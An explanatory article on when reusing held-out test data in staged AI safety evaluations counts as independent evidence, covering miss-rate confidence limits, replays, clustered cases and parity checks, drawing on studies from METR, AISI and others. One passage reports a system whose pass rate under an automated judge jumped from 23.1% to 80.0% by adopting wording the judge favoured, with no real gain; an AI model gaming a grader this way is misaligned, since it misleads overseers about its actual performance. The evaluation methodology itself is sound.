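# When reusing held-out evaluation data counts as independent confirmation in staged safety testing

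## What is a held-out set, and why do staged safety tests use one again?

Developers test AI systems on cases with known answers. To test a filter for dangerous requests, for instance, a company may collect a few hundred requests that experts judged harmful, feed them to the filter and count how many get through. The company uses the result to estimate how the filter will treat future requests, which works only if the collected requests played no part in building the filter. Evaluators call test cases that meet this condition held-out data.

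Safety testing often runs in stages, each ending in a decision, such as to continue, repair, release or stop. Later stages often rerun the system on cases that an earlier stage used. This takes little effort, and engineers have good reasons for it, but people easily mistake a good result on the second run for a second piece of evidence about how safe the system is.

### Training, tuning and held-out data

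Training data are the examples a machine-learning algorithm uses to set a system's parameters, the internal numbers that turn an input into an output. The builders then choose which of several trained versions to keep, how to word the system's instructions, and how suspicious a request must look before a filter blocks it. They base these choices on results on tuning data, also called validation or development data. A held-out set is a set of evaluation cases that the builders use for neither training nor tuning, so that the system's score on them estimates its performance on new cases.

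A system's scores on its training data are a poor guide to how it will do on new cases. A lookup table that stored the right answer to every training request would score perfectly on those requests and have no answer to any other. Training rarely produces anything that crude, but it does fit the system partly to accidental features of the examples. Tuning has a milder form of the same problem. If a team tries twenty sets of instructions and keeps the one that scores best on the tuning cases, part of that score is luck that won't carry over to new cases.

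A held-out set is a set of test cases that the builders had no chance to fit the system to. If the cases are also drawn at random from the population that matters, the system treats them like any others from that population, so its error rate on them estimates its error rate overall. The estimate still has sampling error, which shrinks as the number of cases grows and which statisticians know how to measure. Drawing the cases at random matters as much as keeping them separate from the builders. A test on English requests gives little idea of how a filter handles Portuguese ones, even if the builders carefully kept away from the test.

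Near-copies of held-out items have to stay out of the fitting data too. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared methods for predicting which tasks an AI system will complete. It withheld whole families of related tasks from each fit, because tasks in one family can be so similar that keeping one in would leak information about the rest.

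Evaluators who build no systems of their own need the same separation. They spend much of their effort on elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a system can give. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that elicitation can overstate a system's abilities when evaluators use the same tasks for elicitation and for the final test. Its remedy is to split the tasks into a development set and a test set. METR also splits its tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first use a small "dev set" to choose the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, and to fix spurious failures. They then launch six runs of every task in a larger test set. The separation is still slightly imperfect, since METR often has to restart runs when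 the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to need repair.

Whether a set of cases is "held-out" depends on its history, so it can lose that status. It becomes a used set once anyone who can still change the system, the test or the claim has seen the results, or an automated process with that power has processed them. Fresh data are cases whose contents and results have not influenced any choice about the system, the test or the claim.

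### From development to wide release

Suppose a company builds a classifier, a program that reads each request to a chatbot and flags the harmful ones. Its researchers train and tune several versions, then decide whether one is good enough to freeze, which means fixing and recording it before anyone reads the data they will test it on. The company then runs the first held-out evaluation on the frozen version. If the classifier misses too many harmful requests, it goes back for repair. Otherwise, the company approves it for integration.

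Integration is mostly engineering. The researchers' version may run on one machine in one programming framework, while the product needs to answer millions of users on different hardware, with other code splitting the text and passing it along. Engineers rebuild or adapt the classifier for the product, and the company decides whether the result is ready for real users. If it is, the company starts with a limited release, perhaps to a small share of customers, and then widens access, holds it steady or withdraws the product. Even after a wider release, the company has to decide whether to test again after every update.

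AISI tests a system more intensively when earlier results are more serious. It starts with a few days of automated tests. If the results are worrying, it spends one or two weeks on testing with more manual work. A serious finding at that stage can lead to several weeks of attacks by outside experts, or to studies of whether people do better at a dangerous task with the system's help. AISI described these tiers as work in progress and left open how far results from a lighter tier can substitute for those from a heavier one. It tests systems before and after release, and lists events that might justify another round, such as a major model update or a new web-search tool.

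METR documented the kind of rerun that integration calls for, though it was replacing its own testing software and had no release to decide on. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR had run its tasks on Vivaria, a platform it wrote in 2023, and wanted to move to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it ran five models on its existing tasks on both platforms.

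| Model | Horizon on Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon on Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

Every Inspect figure lies inside the uncertainty range of its Vivaria counterpart, but this is weak reassurance because the ranges can be wide. The range for Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran from 56 to 247 minutes. Because both sides used the same tasks, METR could also compare scores task by task, which was more precise. GPT-4o and o3 did better on Vivaria by more than chance would readily explain, and METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold.

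### Why teams go back to the same cases

The simplest reason to reuse a held-out set is that good test cases are scarce. METR's suite for Time Horizon 1.1 had 228 tasks, and only five were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, which cites METR's statement. This shortage affected METR's March 2026 test of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and it now marks all measurements above 16 hours with that suite as unreliable.

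Writing more long tasks is slow and expensive, partly because METR also wants to know how long people take to do them. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original paper on time horizons, said in a comment on abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025) that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on timing people and had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. Even so, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the newer suite that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

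There are so few hard tasks that a handful can change the result substantially. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left these out, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks on which that model does very well. An evaluator with so few long tasks cannot sensibly split them into one set for this stage and another for the next.

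METR has since updated the suite. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the earlier version as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models had come close to completing everything in it. The update, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The count of five therefore applies to the earlier version. Such tasks are still costly to make, and an evaluator who has paid for them will want to use them more than once.

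Engineers have a separate reason to reuse a held-out set, which would apply even if they had an unlimited supply of new cases. After moving a classifier to another system, they need cases for which the old version's answers are on record. If the new version misses a new request, the move may have broken something, or the classifier may always have missed requests like that one. If it misses a request that the old version flagged, that is much more direct evidence that the move caused the problem.

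Fixed cases also make it possible to compare systems over time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both systems when claiming that one outperforms the other. When METR updated its suite, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the changed tasks and random noise, with a small part due to the new platform. Comparing GPT-4's old figure with GPT-5's new one would have mixed differences between the models with differences between the tests, so METR measured 14 models again on the new suite. Statisticians also depend on shared cases to refine the measure. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) uses results from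 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard the tasks are for AI systems, rather than how long they take people.

In the same playbook, OpenAI warns that repeatedly used cases can end up in a later model's training data, which it calls contamination, and advises evaluators to prefer private or newly built tasks where they can. This is in tension with the advice to keep tasks fixed, but the two recommendations serve different claims. Evaluators need common cases to compare systems, and cases the system has not encountered to estimate its performance on unseen ones.

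### Six misses in 300

Suppose the company's researchers freeze a version of the classifier and run it on a held-out set of 300 harmful requests, drawn at random from the kind of harmful traffic the company expects. The classifier fails to flag 6 of them, so its miss rate, the share of harmful requests it fails to flag, is 6/300, or 2.0%. The company decided in advance that the miss rate must be below 5% to pass the first stage and below 3.5% for wider release.

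The classifier appears to meet both requirements, but they apply to its miss rate over all the harmful requests it might receive, and 2.0% is only its rate in this sample. Another 300 requests would probably give a different count. If the true miss rate were exactly 2.0%, the classifier would miss between 2 and 11 requests in about 96 out of 100 such samples. A classifier with a higher true miss rate could also have missed only 6 by luck.

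The company therefore asks how bad the classifier could be and still produce a result this good without a remarkable stroke of luck. At a true miss rate of 5% it would miss 15 requests on average, and the chance of 6 or fewer is about 0.7%. At 3.5% the average is 10.5, and the chance of 6 or fewer is nearly 10%, which is nothing remarkable. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit is the miss rate *p* at which this chance comes to 5%:

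$$\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{300}{k}p^k(1-p)^{300-k}=0.05$$

Each term on the left is the probability of exactly *k* misses in 300 independent cases. The solution is about 3.9%. "Exact" means the calculation uses these probabilities directly, without a bell-curve approximation, and "one-sided" means the company is guarding only against a miss rate higher than it thinks.

The 95% means that if a tester repeatedly drew fresh samples and computed a limit from each in this way, at least 95% of those limits would be at or above the true miss rate. It doesn't mean that this particular classifier has a 95% probability of a miss rate below 3.9%. That claim would also require an assumption about which miss rates were likely before the test.

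The classifier meets the first requirement, because 3.9% is below 5%. The result leaves open whether it meets the requirement for wider release. A true rate of 3.5% or slightly more is compatible with the result, but the best single estimate is 2.0%, and one fewer miss would have brought the limit just under 3.5%.

Engineers now port the classifier to the production system, and the company would like to make two claims about it:

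- "The production version flags the same requests as the version the researchers tested."
- "The production version misses fewer than 3.5% of the harmful requests that users will send."

The sentence about matching versions is an implementation claim, a claim that software does what its specification or an earlier version does. The sentence about users' requests is a statistical claim because it concerns a rate over a population of mostly untested cases. OpenAI advises evaluators to state which claim a test is meant to support. This matters here because a single number can seem to support both.

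The engineers run the production version on the same 300 requests, and the classifier again misses 6. Running a system again on a used set is a replay.

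## Does testing again on the same cases add evidence?

The classifier in the example is deterministic, so the same request always produces the same output. The researchers' version had already missed 6 requests and flagged the other 294, so if the engineers ported it correctly, their replay had to produce the same 6 misses. This would have happened whether the true miss rate was 1%, 3.5% or 8%, so the replay adds no evidence about which rate is correct.

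Statisticians measure how far a result favours one hypothesis over another by the likelihood ratio, which divides the result's probability under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. At a true miss rate of 2%, the chance of exactly 6 misses in 300 random requests is about 16%. At 3.5% it is 5%. The original test therefore favours 2% over 3.5% by a factor of about 3.2. Given that result, the replay has probability 1 at both rates, so its likelihood ratio is 1. With *D*₁ for the original result, *D*₂ for the replay and *p* for the true miss rate:

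$$P(D_1,D_2\mid p)=P(D_1\mid p)\,P(D_2\mid D_1,p)=P(D_1\mid p)\times 1$$

The replay multiplies the probability of the data by a factor that does not depend on *p*. Any method based on that probability therefore gives the same result before and after the replay, and the upper limit on the miss rate stays at 3.9%.

A replay makes the result more trustworthy, since someone could have miscounted the first time, and that is a good reason to run one. But it doesn't lower the 3.9% limit, which is calculated as if the count of 6 is correct. The limit is higher than the observed 2.0% to allow for luck in which 300 requests were sampled, and the replay uses the same 300.

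### Counting the same misses twice

Adding the two runs together makes the upper limit too low, because the formula assumes 600 independent requests and the company has tested only 300. Twelve misses in 600 is still 2.0%, but the upper limit falls to about 3.2%, so the classifier seems to meet the 3.5% requirement for wider release. Ten runs would give 60 misses in 3,000 and a limit of about 2.5%. With enough runs, the limit would approach 2.0% even though the company had tested no new requests.

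This mistake makes it easier for a bad classifier to pass. Calculated correctly, the 3.5% requirement allows at most 5 misses in 300 requests, and a classifier whose true miss rate is exactly 3.5% has a 4.8% chance of passing. If the analyst counts every request twice, the requirement allows 6 misses and that chance rises to 9.8%. If the analyst counts every request ten times, it allows 8 misses and the chance rises to 27%, although the analyst would still report a "95%" limit in both cases.

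If the second 300 requests had been a new random sample and had also produced 6 misses, the count of 12 misses in 600 requests would have been genuine. The 3.2% limit would also have been sound, provided the company had decided in advance how to combine the two stages.

### When the outputs vary

A filter built on a language model may give different answers to the same request, because such models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. *evalci* (2026), a paper that presents a software library for analysing evaluations, reports that one model's scores can then differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two different models. A second run on the same 300 requests could therefore give a different result, so it does add some evidence.

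How much it adds depends on where the variation comes from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger population and splits the variance of the scores into two parts. Between-item variance reflects the fact that some items are harder for the system than others. Within-item variance reflects the system's inconsistency on one and the same item. If a tester runs *n* independent items *K* times each and averages everything, the variance of the average is

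$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean})=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{nK}$$

More runs shrink only the term with *K* in it, whereas more items shrink both.

Suppose the company's filter misses 2% of harmful requests, and its output on the same request can vary from run to run. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the variance of a single result is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Suppose also that this variance splits equally between and within items, at 0.0098 each. A filter that flips a coin on 4% of harmful requests and always catches the rest has almost exactly this split. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured miss rate and the true one, would be as follows.

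| Test | Answers to score | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 requests, one run each | 300 | 0.81 |
| 300 requests, two runs each | 600 | 0.70 |
| 300 requests, ten runs each | 3,000 | 0.60 |
| 300 requests, infinitely many runs each | infinite | 0.57 |
| The same 300 plus 300 new ones, one run each | 600 | 0.57 |

One pass over 300 new requests improves the estimate as much as rerunning the old ones indefinitely. The pooling mistake is easy to make here too, because the answers differ from run to run. An analyst who treated ten runs as 3,000 independent requests would report a standard error of 0.26 points when the true one is 0.60. Miller warns against this calculation because several answers to one question are not independent draws.

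The equal split is only an assumption. If every harmful request had the same 2% chance of getting through, all the variance would be within items, and a rerun would be worth as much as a fresh set. A deterministic filter is at the opposite extreme, with no within-item variance for reruns to reduce. Real tasks fall at different points between the two. In *New Report*, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on each question about simple tables than on each question about logical fallacies, but their performance varied more across the table questions. Reruns would therefore do relatively more to steady the score on the fallacy questions, while a better estimate for the table questions would need more questions.

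Reruns can be an excellent way to find out which of two filters is better while revealing little about how many harmful requests either will miss. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) examined the difference in scores between two models on the same questions, for more than 100,000 pairs of language models. Run-to-run variation in that difference was typically larger than variation from the choice of questions. On one software-engineering test, the error from the choice of questions was only about a sixth of the error from random outputs. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the luck in the choice of questions. That luck does not cancel when a company measures a single filter's miss rate.

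METR's six runs of every task likewise steady the score on each one, but they can't make up for its shortage of long tasks.

Setting the temperature to zero makes every run agree, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The within-item variance disappears, but the between-item variance, which reruns can't reduce, triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The change can also shift the average score, in which case the tester has measured a different system from the one people use.

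Reruns alone are enough only when the tested cases are the only ones that matter. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions. Similarly, a company that had promised to block 300 particular known attacks would only need to know how reliably its filter blocks those 300. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the report behind NIST's comparison, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. The company's claim about users' requests concerns generalized accuracy.

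### Cases that resemble each other

New cases can repeat old ones in part. A team short of harmful requests may take 100 originals and write two rewordings of each. It now has 300 requests, but a filter that misses an original will often miss its rewordings too, so the team has learned less than 300 unrelated requests would have taught it. Statisticians call such a family a cluster. If a cluster has *m* members and the results within it have correlation *r*, it is worth

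$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent cases. At *r* = 0 the members are unrelated and the cluster is worth *m* cases. At *r* = 1 they always succeed or fail together, and it is worth one. With *r* = 0.5, each family of three is worth 1.5 cases and the team's 300 requests are worth 150.

The formula also covers reruns. An exact replay turns each request into a cluster of two with correlation 1, which counts as 2/(1 + 1) = 1 case. For the random filter with equally split variance, *r* is 0.5, so ten runs of a request count as about 1.8 cases. More runs can never raise this number above 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

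The loss can be large in ordinary tests. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without allowing for clusters. MGSM has 2,500 mathematics questions, made up of 250 questions that each appear in ten languages. Allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The 2,500 questions are therefore equivalent to about 700 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.28 between scores on versions of the same question. DROP asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. Allowing for clusters tripled its standard error, so its questions are equivalent to only about 1,000 independent ones.

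Clusters cause a further problem when they are split across two sets, because some of the luck in the old set's results then carries over to the "new" one. This can easily happen by accident now that language models can write test cases in bulk. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, wanted separate training, selection and test sets for work on safety instructions but had only 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They used a language model to expand the collection to 300 pairs, then divided it into three sets of 100 with matching proportions of each harm category and similar difficulty. Matching makes the sets comparable but doesn't make them independent. If a model produces new requests by varying old ones, each original and its variants need to go into the same set, for the same reason that METR withholds whole families of related tasks.

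### What each kind of repetition can reveal

Testers use "we repeated the test" for several quite different exercises. The table starts with the one that changes least.

| What the tester repeats | Errors it can reveal | Errors it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Same items, same outputs | Faults in the software, the scoring script or the records | Luck in the choice of items |
| Same items, new random outputs | Inconsistency from run to run | Luck in the choice of items |
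| Variants of the same items | Dependence on wording, format or language | Luck in the choice of the original items |
| New items from the same source | Luck in the choice of items | Biases of the source, such as a lack of Portuguese requests |
| New items from another source | Biases of the original source | Mistakes in a scoring method that both tests use |
| A new judge or laboratory | Scoring mistakes and peculiarities of one team's set-up | Luck in the choice of items, if the items are the same |

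The fourth row marks the most important change for the company, because nothing in the rows above it can independently confirm a miss rate. Independent confirmation needs data that did not shape the claim and whose sampling errors are unrelated to those of the first result.

The tests in the upper rows still detect real problems. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* points out that one model may beat another with one prompt template and lose with a different one. A tester who kept the same template would miss this reversal, even with thousands of new questions.

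Using a new judge can matter as much as using new items. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system whose developers used an automated judge to rate the reasons it gave for its decisions. A change to the system's instructions raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system adopted wording that the judge scored highly, but its precision at identifying defects did not change. New items scored by the same judge would probably have confirmed the 80%, since the mistake was in the scoring. So a stage that sends the old items to an outside laboratory can still miss problems with those items, and a stage that draws new items but keeps the old judge can still miss scoring errors.

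### Two studies that went on to new data

In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that judge whether a set of text passages contains all the evidence needed to answer a question. The evidence often forms a chain, as when one passage names a film's director and another gives that director's birthplace. Changing the director's name in the second passage breaks the chain, but a system might detect the edit without following the chain. The researchers therefore added a control in which they changed the name in both passages, which kept the chain intact. They subtracted each system's reaction to this control from its reaction to the broken chain and called the result chain selectivity.

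After exploring one dataset, and before scoring any new pairs, the researchers fixed three predictions. The first was that every system trained for the task would react more to the editing than to the broken chain. The second was that an untrained language model, used as the reference judge, would do the opposite. Both predictions held on 122 new pairs with real names and 98 with invented ones. The third was that the judge would react more strongly to the editing when the names were real. The result was in the predicted direction, but the researchers did not count it as a pass or a fail. The judge's selectivity on the real names was +0.139, with a 95% interval from 0.025 to 0.262.

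The weakness was that many pairs drew on the same documents. When Han and colleagues grouped connected pairs, the 220 pairs formed 52 groups of very unequal size. They calculated an effective number of groups by squaring the total number of pairs and dividing by the sum of the squared group sizes, which gave about 18. A second dataset was worse because one group held 76% of its 436 pairs, which left fewer than two effective groups however the rest divided up. The judge's selectivity was positive on this dataset too, as predicted, but the prediction about the trained systems failed.

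For a proper confirmation, the team used a portion of a third dataset, HotpotQA, that none of the systems had seen in training or selection. The first version of the new set failed their overlap check because some of its key passages had the same titles as passages in the earlier sets. Before scoring any system, they changed the rule to exclude every such pair, which removed 197 of 2,650 pairs. They also dropped questions that the underlying model could answer without the passages, which left 2,276 pairs, each in its own group.

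On this clean set, five of the six trained systems behaved as predicted. The exception was the judge, whose selectivity was +0.018, with an interval from −0.007 to +0.042. The prediction failed because the interval includes zero. The whole interval is also below the earlier estimate of +0.139. More runs on the original 122 pairs would have kept producing estimates close to +0.139.

That doesn't prove the first result was luck, because HotpotQA may contain a different kind of question and both results could hold for their own data. Han and colleagues claim only that the pattern failed on this set. They also note that excluding shared documents removes the ones that datasets use most often, which may make the remaining data less typical. They disclose that they changed the overlap rule after the first check, but no system had yet received a score on the set, so the change couldn't have favoured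 a particular result.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, retested many more claims. They had an AI agent turn questions about brain scans into 289 analysis plans. Each plan specified a comparison, the groups of people to use and the standard for success, and the software froze the plan before reading any outcomes. Ordinary code then ran the analysis and applied five checks: the number of tests tried, differences between scanners or sites, the sample's power to detect a modest effect, stability under alternative analyses, and replication in a second group of people. The system confirmed the 74 claims that passed every check and withheld the other 215.

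The researchers later ran the unchanged plans on reserved data that had not been used to reach these verdicts. They could include 65 of the confirmed claims and 144 of the withheld ones.

| Result on the reserved data | Initially confirmed (65) | Initially withheld (144) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all five gates | 16 (25%) | 5 (3%) |
| Passed the replication gate | 41 (63%) | 22 (15%) |

The gates are deterministic, so a replay on the original data would have confirmed all 74 claims again. But the 25% figure makes the first verdicts look worse than they were. Of the 65 confirmed claims, 39 failed the power gate, and 22 of those passed everything else. The power gate depends on the design and the sample size, so failing it means that the reserved sample was too small, and the effect may still exist. The replication gate, which requires an effect that is in the same direction and unlikely to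 arise by chance, is a fairer guide, but 24 of the 65 claims failed it. Some of these may be real effects that a small sample missed, while others probably passed the first time by luck.

The first verdicts were still informative, since confirmed claims passed the replication gate about four times as often as withheld ones. But nobody could have learned either pass rate by rerunning the plans on the original data.

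### A valid score can still share its errors

Suppose the company now considers buying a rival classifier. The rival's developers have never seen the 300 requests or any results on them, and the company has not yet used the set to choose between products. The rival also misses 6. The requests are as good as a new random sample for this classifier, so the upper limit on its miss rate is 3.9%, with the usual 95% guarantee.

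Both classifiers were tested on the same 300 requests, so their good scores are not independent evidence that such filters work well on the company's traffic. If those requests happened to include unusually few hard ones, both classifiers would look better than they are. Each limit has at most a 5% chance of being too low. With two separate random sets, the chance that both limits are too low is at most 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. With one shared set, that chance can be as high as 5%, and it is close to 5% when the classifiers tend to miss the same requests.

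Testing the first classifier and its rival on the same cases helps when the company wants to know which is better. Miller shows that using the same questions for two systems reduces the variance of the difference between their scores. The reduction grows with the covariance of the scores, which is higher when the systems tend to get the same questions wrong. But higher covariance also makes the rival's score a poorer check on the first classifier's.

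The company's production version is the extreme case, because it misses exactly the same requests as the version the researchers tested. The 3.9% limit also applies to the production version, as long as nobody chose or adjusted it in response to its results on the 300 requests, which would bias the score. But testing it on those same requests doesn't lower the limit, so the company still can't show that the miss rate is below 3.5% without trying some new ones.

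## What does a replay show about the implementation?

The replay is much better evidence for the company's other claim, that the production version flags the same requests as the version the researchers tested. A replay run only to see whether two implementations give the same outputs on the same inputs is a parity check.

Regression tests are closely related. Engineers rerun stored cases after every change to check whether it broke something that used to work. After a deliberate update, some differences are welcome. An updated classifier might catch three of the six requests it used to miss, and miss one that it used to flag. Total misses fall from six to four, but the engineers still need to know about the new one. A set that can no longer confirm a miss rate remains useful for regression testing, as Meiklejohn (2026) points out in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, an account of building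 software that recognises songs in concert recordings.

### How engineers run a parity check

Before anyone ports the classifier, engineers store the requests exactly as the classifier received them, along with its output on each one. They also record the version of everything that could affect the output, including the parameters, the code that prepares the text and the software libraries. Liu, in *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety*, warns against setting up an experiment with whatever library versions are newest. The libraries' default behaviour may change within months, and the same experiment would then give a different result.

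The stored outputs need to be detailed. Suppose the classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1 and flags it at 0.5 or above. If the researchers kept only the total of 6 misses, the engineers can compare only totals. Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026) faced this limit in *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category*. They studied whether three AI models trained on gene activity help to predict how strongly a cell reacts when researchers suppress one of its genes, and they allowed only one run on the final test data. They saved every prediction from that run for one model, but only summary scores for the other two. For those two, they could not calculate confidence intervals without using the test data again, and nobody could compare a later implementation's predictions with the originals item by item.

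The engineers then run the production version on the raw requests, through every step that a real request would take. A shortcut here can make the check worthless. In Meiklejohn's project, the same performance could at first appear in both the training data and the held-out data, which contaminated the results. An integrity check passed anyway. It compared a value pinned in a manifest, a file that records what a version of the project should contain, with a value re-derived from a cached baseline. Meiklejohn found that both values came from the same contaminated computation, so the match only looked like independent confirmation. The company would make a similar mistake if its production test read the researchers' saved scores from a cache instead of computing new ones, because it would be comparing those scores with themselves.

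Next, the engineers compare the two outputs for each request. The flags should be identical, but the scores need a tolerance, which is the largest difference that still counts as agreement. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, and different hardware often uses a different order. The company might set the tolerance at 0.00001. It has to do this before the comparison, because an engineer who has already seen a difference of 0.003 will find it easy to argue that 0.005 is close enough.

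Shoeibi and Yousefi rehearsed their analysis on training and validation data before the final test. The final-test software then recomputed the validation scores for five kinds of predictor, each trained from five random starting points, and matched the earlier scores almost exactly. The largest difference was 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶, far below the tolerances of 10⁻⁵ for one dataset and 10⁻⁶ for the other. For numbers between 0.5 and 1, where the main scores lay, that is the gap between one number and the next in the computer's standard format, so the check would have passed under any sensible tolerance.

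The last step is to trace every mismatch to its cause, including the small ones, because an unexplained difference that is harmless on the stored cases might be larger on others. This isn't always possible. Shoeibi and Yousefi also fitted a simpler comparison model, which used gene activity directly. On one dataset, it scored 0.7652 in one run and 0.7607 in another with the same specification, and the cause can't be determined from the records. The difference changed none of the study's conclusions, but it is thousands of times larger than the tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

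If a filter's outputs vary at random, the engineers can't expect an exact match. They can use the same random numbers in both runs, or compare an earlier step that does not vary, such as the exact text that reaches the model.

### Why equal totals are not enough

Suppose the production version also misses 6 of the 300 requests, but they aren't all the same 6.

| | Production version flags | Production version misses |
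|---|---|---|
| Researchers' version flags | 292 | 2 |
| Researchers' version misses | 2 | 4 |

Both versions have a miss rate of 2.0%, but they disagree on four requests. The port misses two that the original version flagged, and happens to flag two that the original missed. Six misses in 300 is still a valid estimate of the production version's miss rate, provided nobody adjusted that version to these requests. But the claim that the two versions flag the same requests is false, and the engineers need to find the fault in the port that causes the differences.

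*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a fault of this kind. A programming competition scored agents built on Google's Gemma 4 models and let each team submit only one agent a day, so Nguyen built a local copy of the scoring system. The local model's name contained "gemma4", which led the agent software to put the wrong label on the results of the agent's tool calls. The error was not apparent from the totals, as the agent solved 3 and 5 of 24 tasks in two local runs, and 4 and 4 on the competition's hardware and software. Nguyen then rebuilt the prompts with each label and compared their lengths in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, with the lengths the local server had recorded. Of 114 lengths, 106 matched with the wrong label and none matched with the right one.

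The length of a prompt is also a kind of total, so comparing lengths can miss faults. Nguyen later planted faults to find out which ones the checks would catch. Counting tokens caught 13 of 21 faults in the prompt template, because the other 8 left the length unchanged. Comparing the tokens themselves caught 24 of 24. Planting faults is good practice for any parity check, since a check that has never failed might be unable to fail. It would have exposed the circular comparison in Meiklejohn's project, for example.

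Some summaries are much harder to match by accident than others. Two different classifiers can easily both miss 6 requests. Shoeibi and Yousefi also compared summary scores, but two different sets of predictions would hardly ever give scores that agree to about sixteen decimal places.

A fault in the implementation can also leave the average result almost unchanged. Nguyen ran an experiment with 231 tasks to measure the effect of the wrong label. The label altered 89% of the requests to the model, but the estimated change in the share of tasks solved was −0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.2. The same experiment detected no change from three other prompt faults. It took 4,620 runs of the agent, whereas comparing the prompts takes little work and identifies the fault directly.

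### Which faults a parity check can find

Different faults leave different patterns in the comparison, which helps engineers to trace them. These are examples for the company's classifier.

| Fault in the port | Example | Pattern in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | The production code cuts long requests short | Only long requests differ |
| Threshold | The production version flags at 0.6 instead of 0.5 | Scores match, but some flags differ |
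| Version | The engineers loaded an older set of parameters | Most scores differ, with no simple pattern |
| Numerical | The new hardware uses less precise numbers | Scores differ slightly, and flags change only near the threshold |
| Scoring | The new script counts an error message as a flag | Outputs match, but the number of misses differs |

A replay can't reveal a fault that both versions share. If the researchers' code deletes everything inside quotation marks and the engineers copy that code, both versions will miss a harmful request in quotation marks. Writing the second version from scratch makes shared faults less likely. For Nguyen's project, AI agents wrote separate implementations of the same rule for deciding whether a change to the coding agent counts as an improvement. The implementations gave the same result on all 280 test datasets. For an amended rule, they agreed on 193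 of 194, but only after the agents had settled on one reading of it. If both writers had misread the rule in the same way, all the results would have matched even though they were wrong.

A parity check also cannot detect wrong labels, because it compares outputs with each other, not with the correct answers. Nor can it detect errors in a scoring script that both stages use. Liu recounts, without citing a source, that a benchmark script accepted the answer "$5" and rejected "5 dollars". Running that script again would repeat the mistake.

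To find such errors, testers need cases where they know what the score should be. Before any agent ran on a coding task, Nguyen graded the task with a correct fix, which had to pass, and with no fix, which had to fail. The grader passed the empty submission on one of 580 tasks, so Nguyen removed that task. Comparing two machines would not have exposed this fault if the grader made the same mistake on both. Nguyen also repeated 1,016 of these gradings on a second machine or with different software, and no result changed.

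Finally, the stored inputs may not include the kinds that the production version mishandles. The company's set contains only harmful requests, so the replay can't show whether the production version has begun to flag harmless ones. If the set is entirely in English, the engineers won't notice that the new code garbles accented letters.

### How rare a fault can escape

A parity check does have some statistical content, but it concerns disagreement between the two versions. Suppose the port contains a fault that changes the flag on a share *q* of harmful requests. If the 300 requests are a random sample, and the engineers have not adjusted the port to them, the chance that none of the 300 shows the fault is

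$$(1-q)^{300}$$

If a fault affects 1% of harmful requests, the chance that a replay of 300 misses it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if the versions match on all 300, the 95% upper limit on the share of harmful requests they treat differently is about 1%. The replay is more likely to miss rarer faults.

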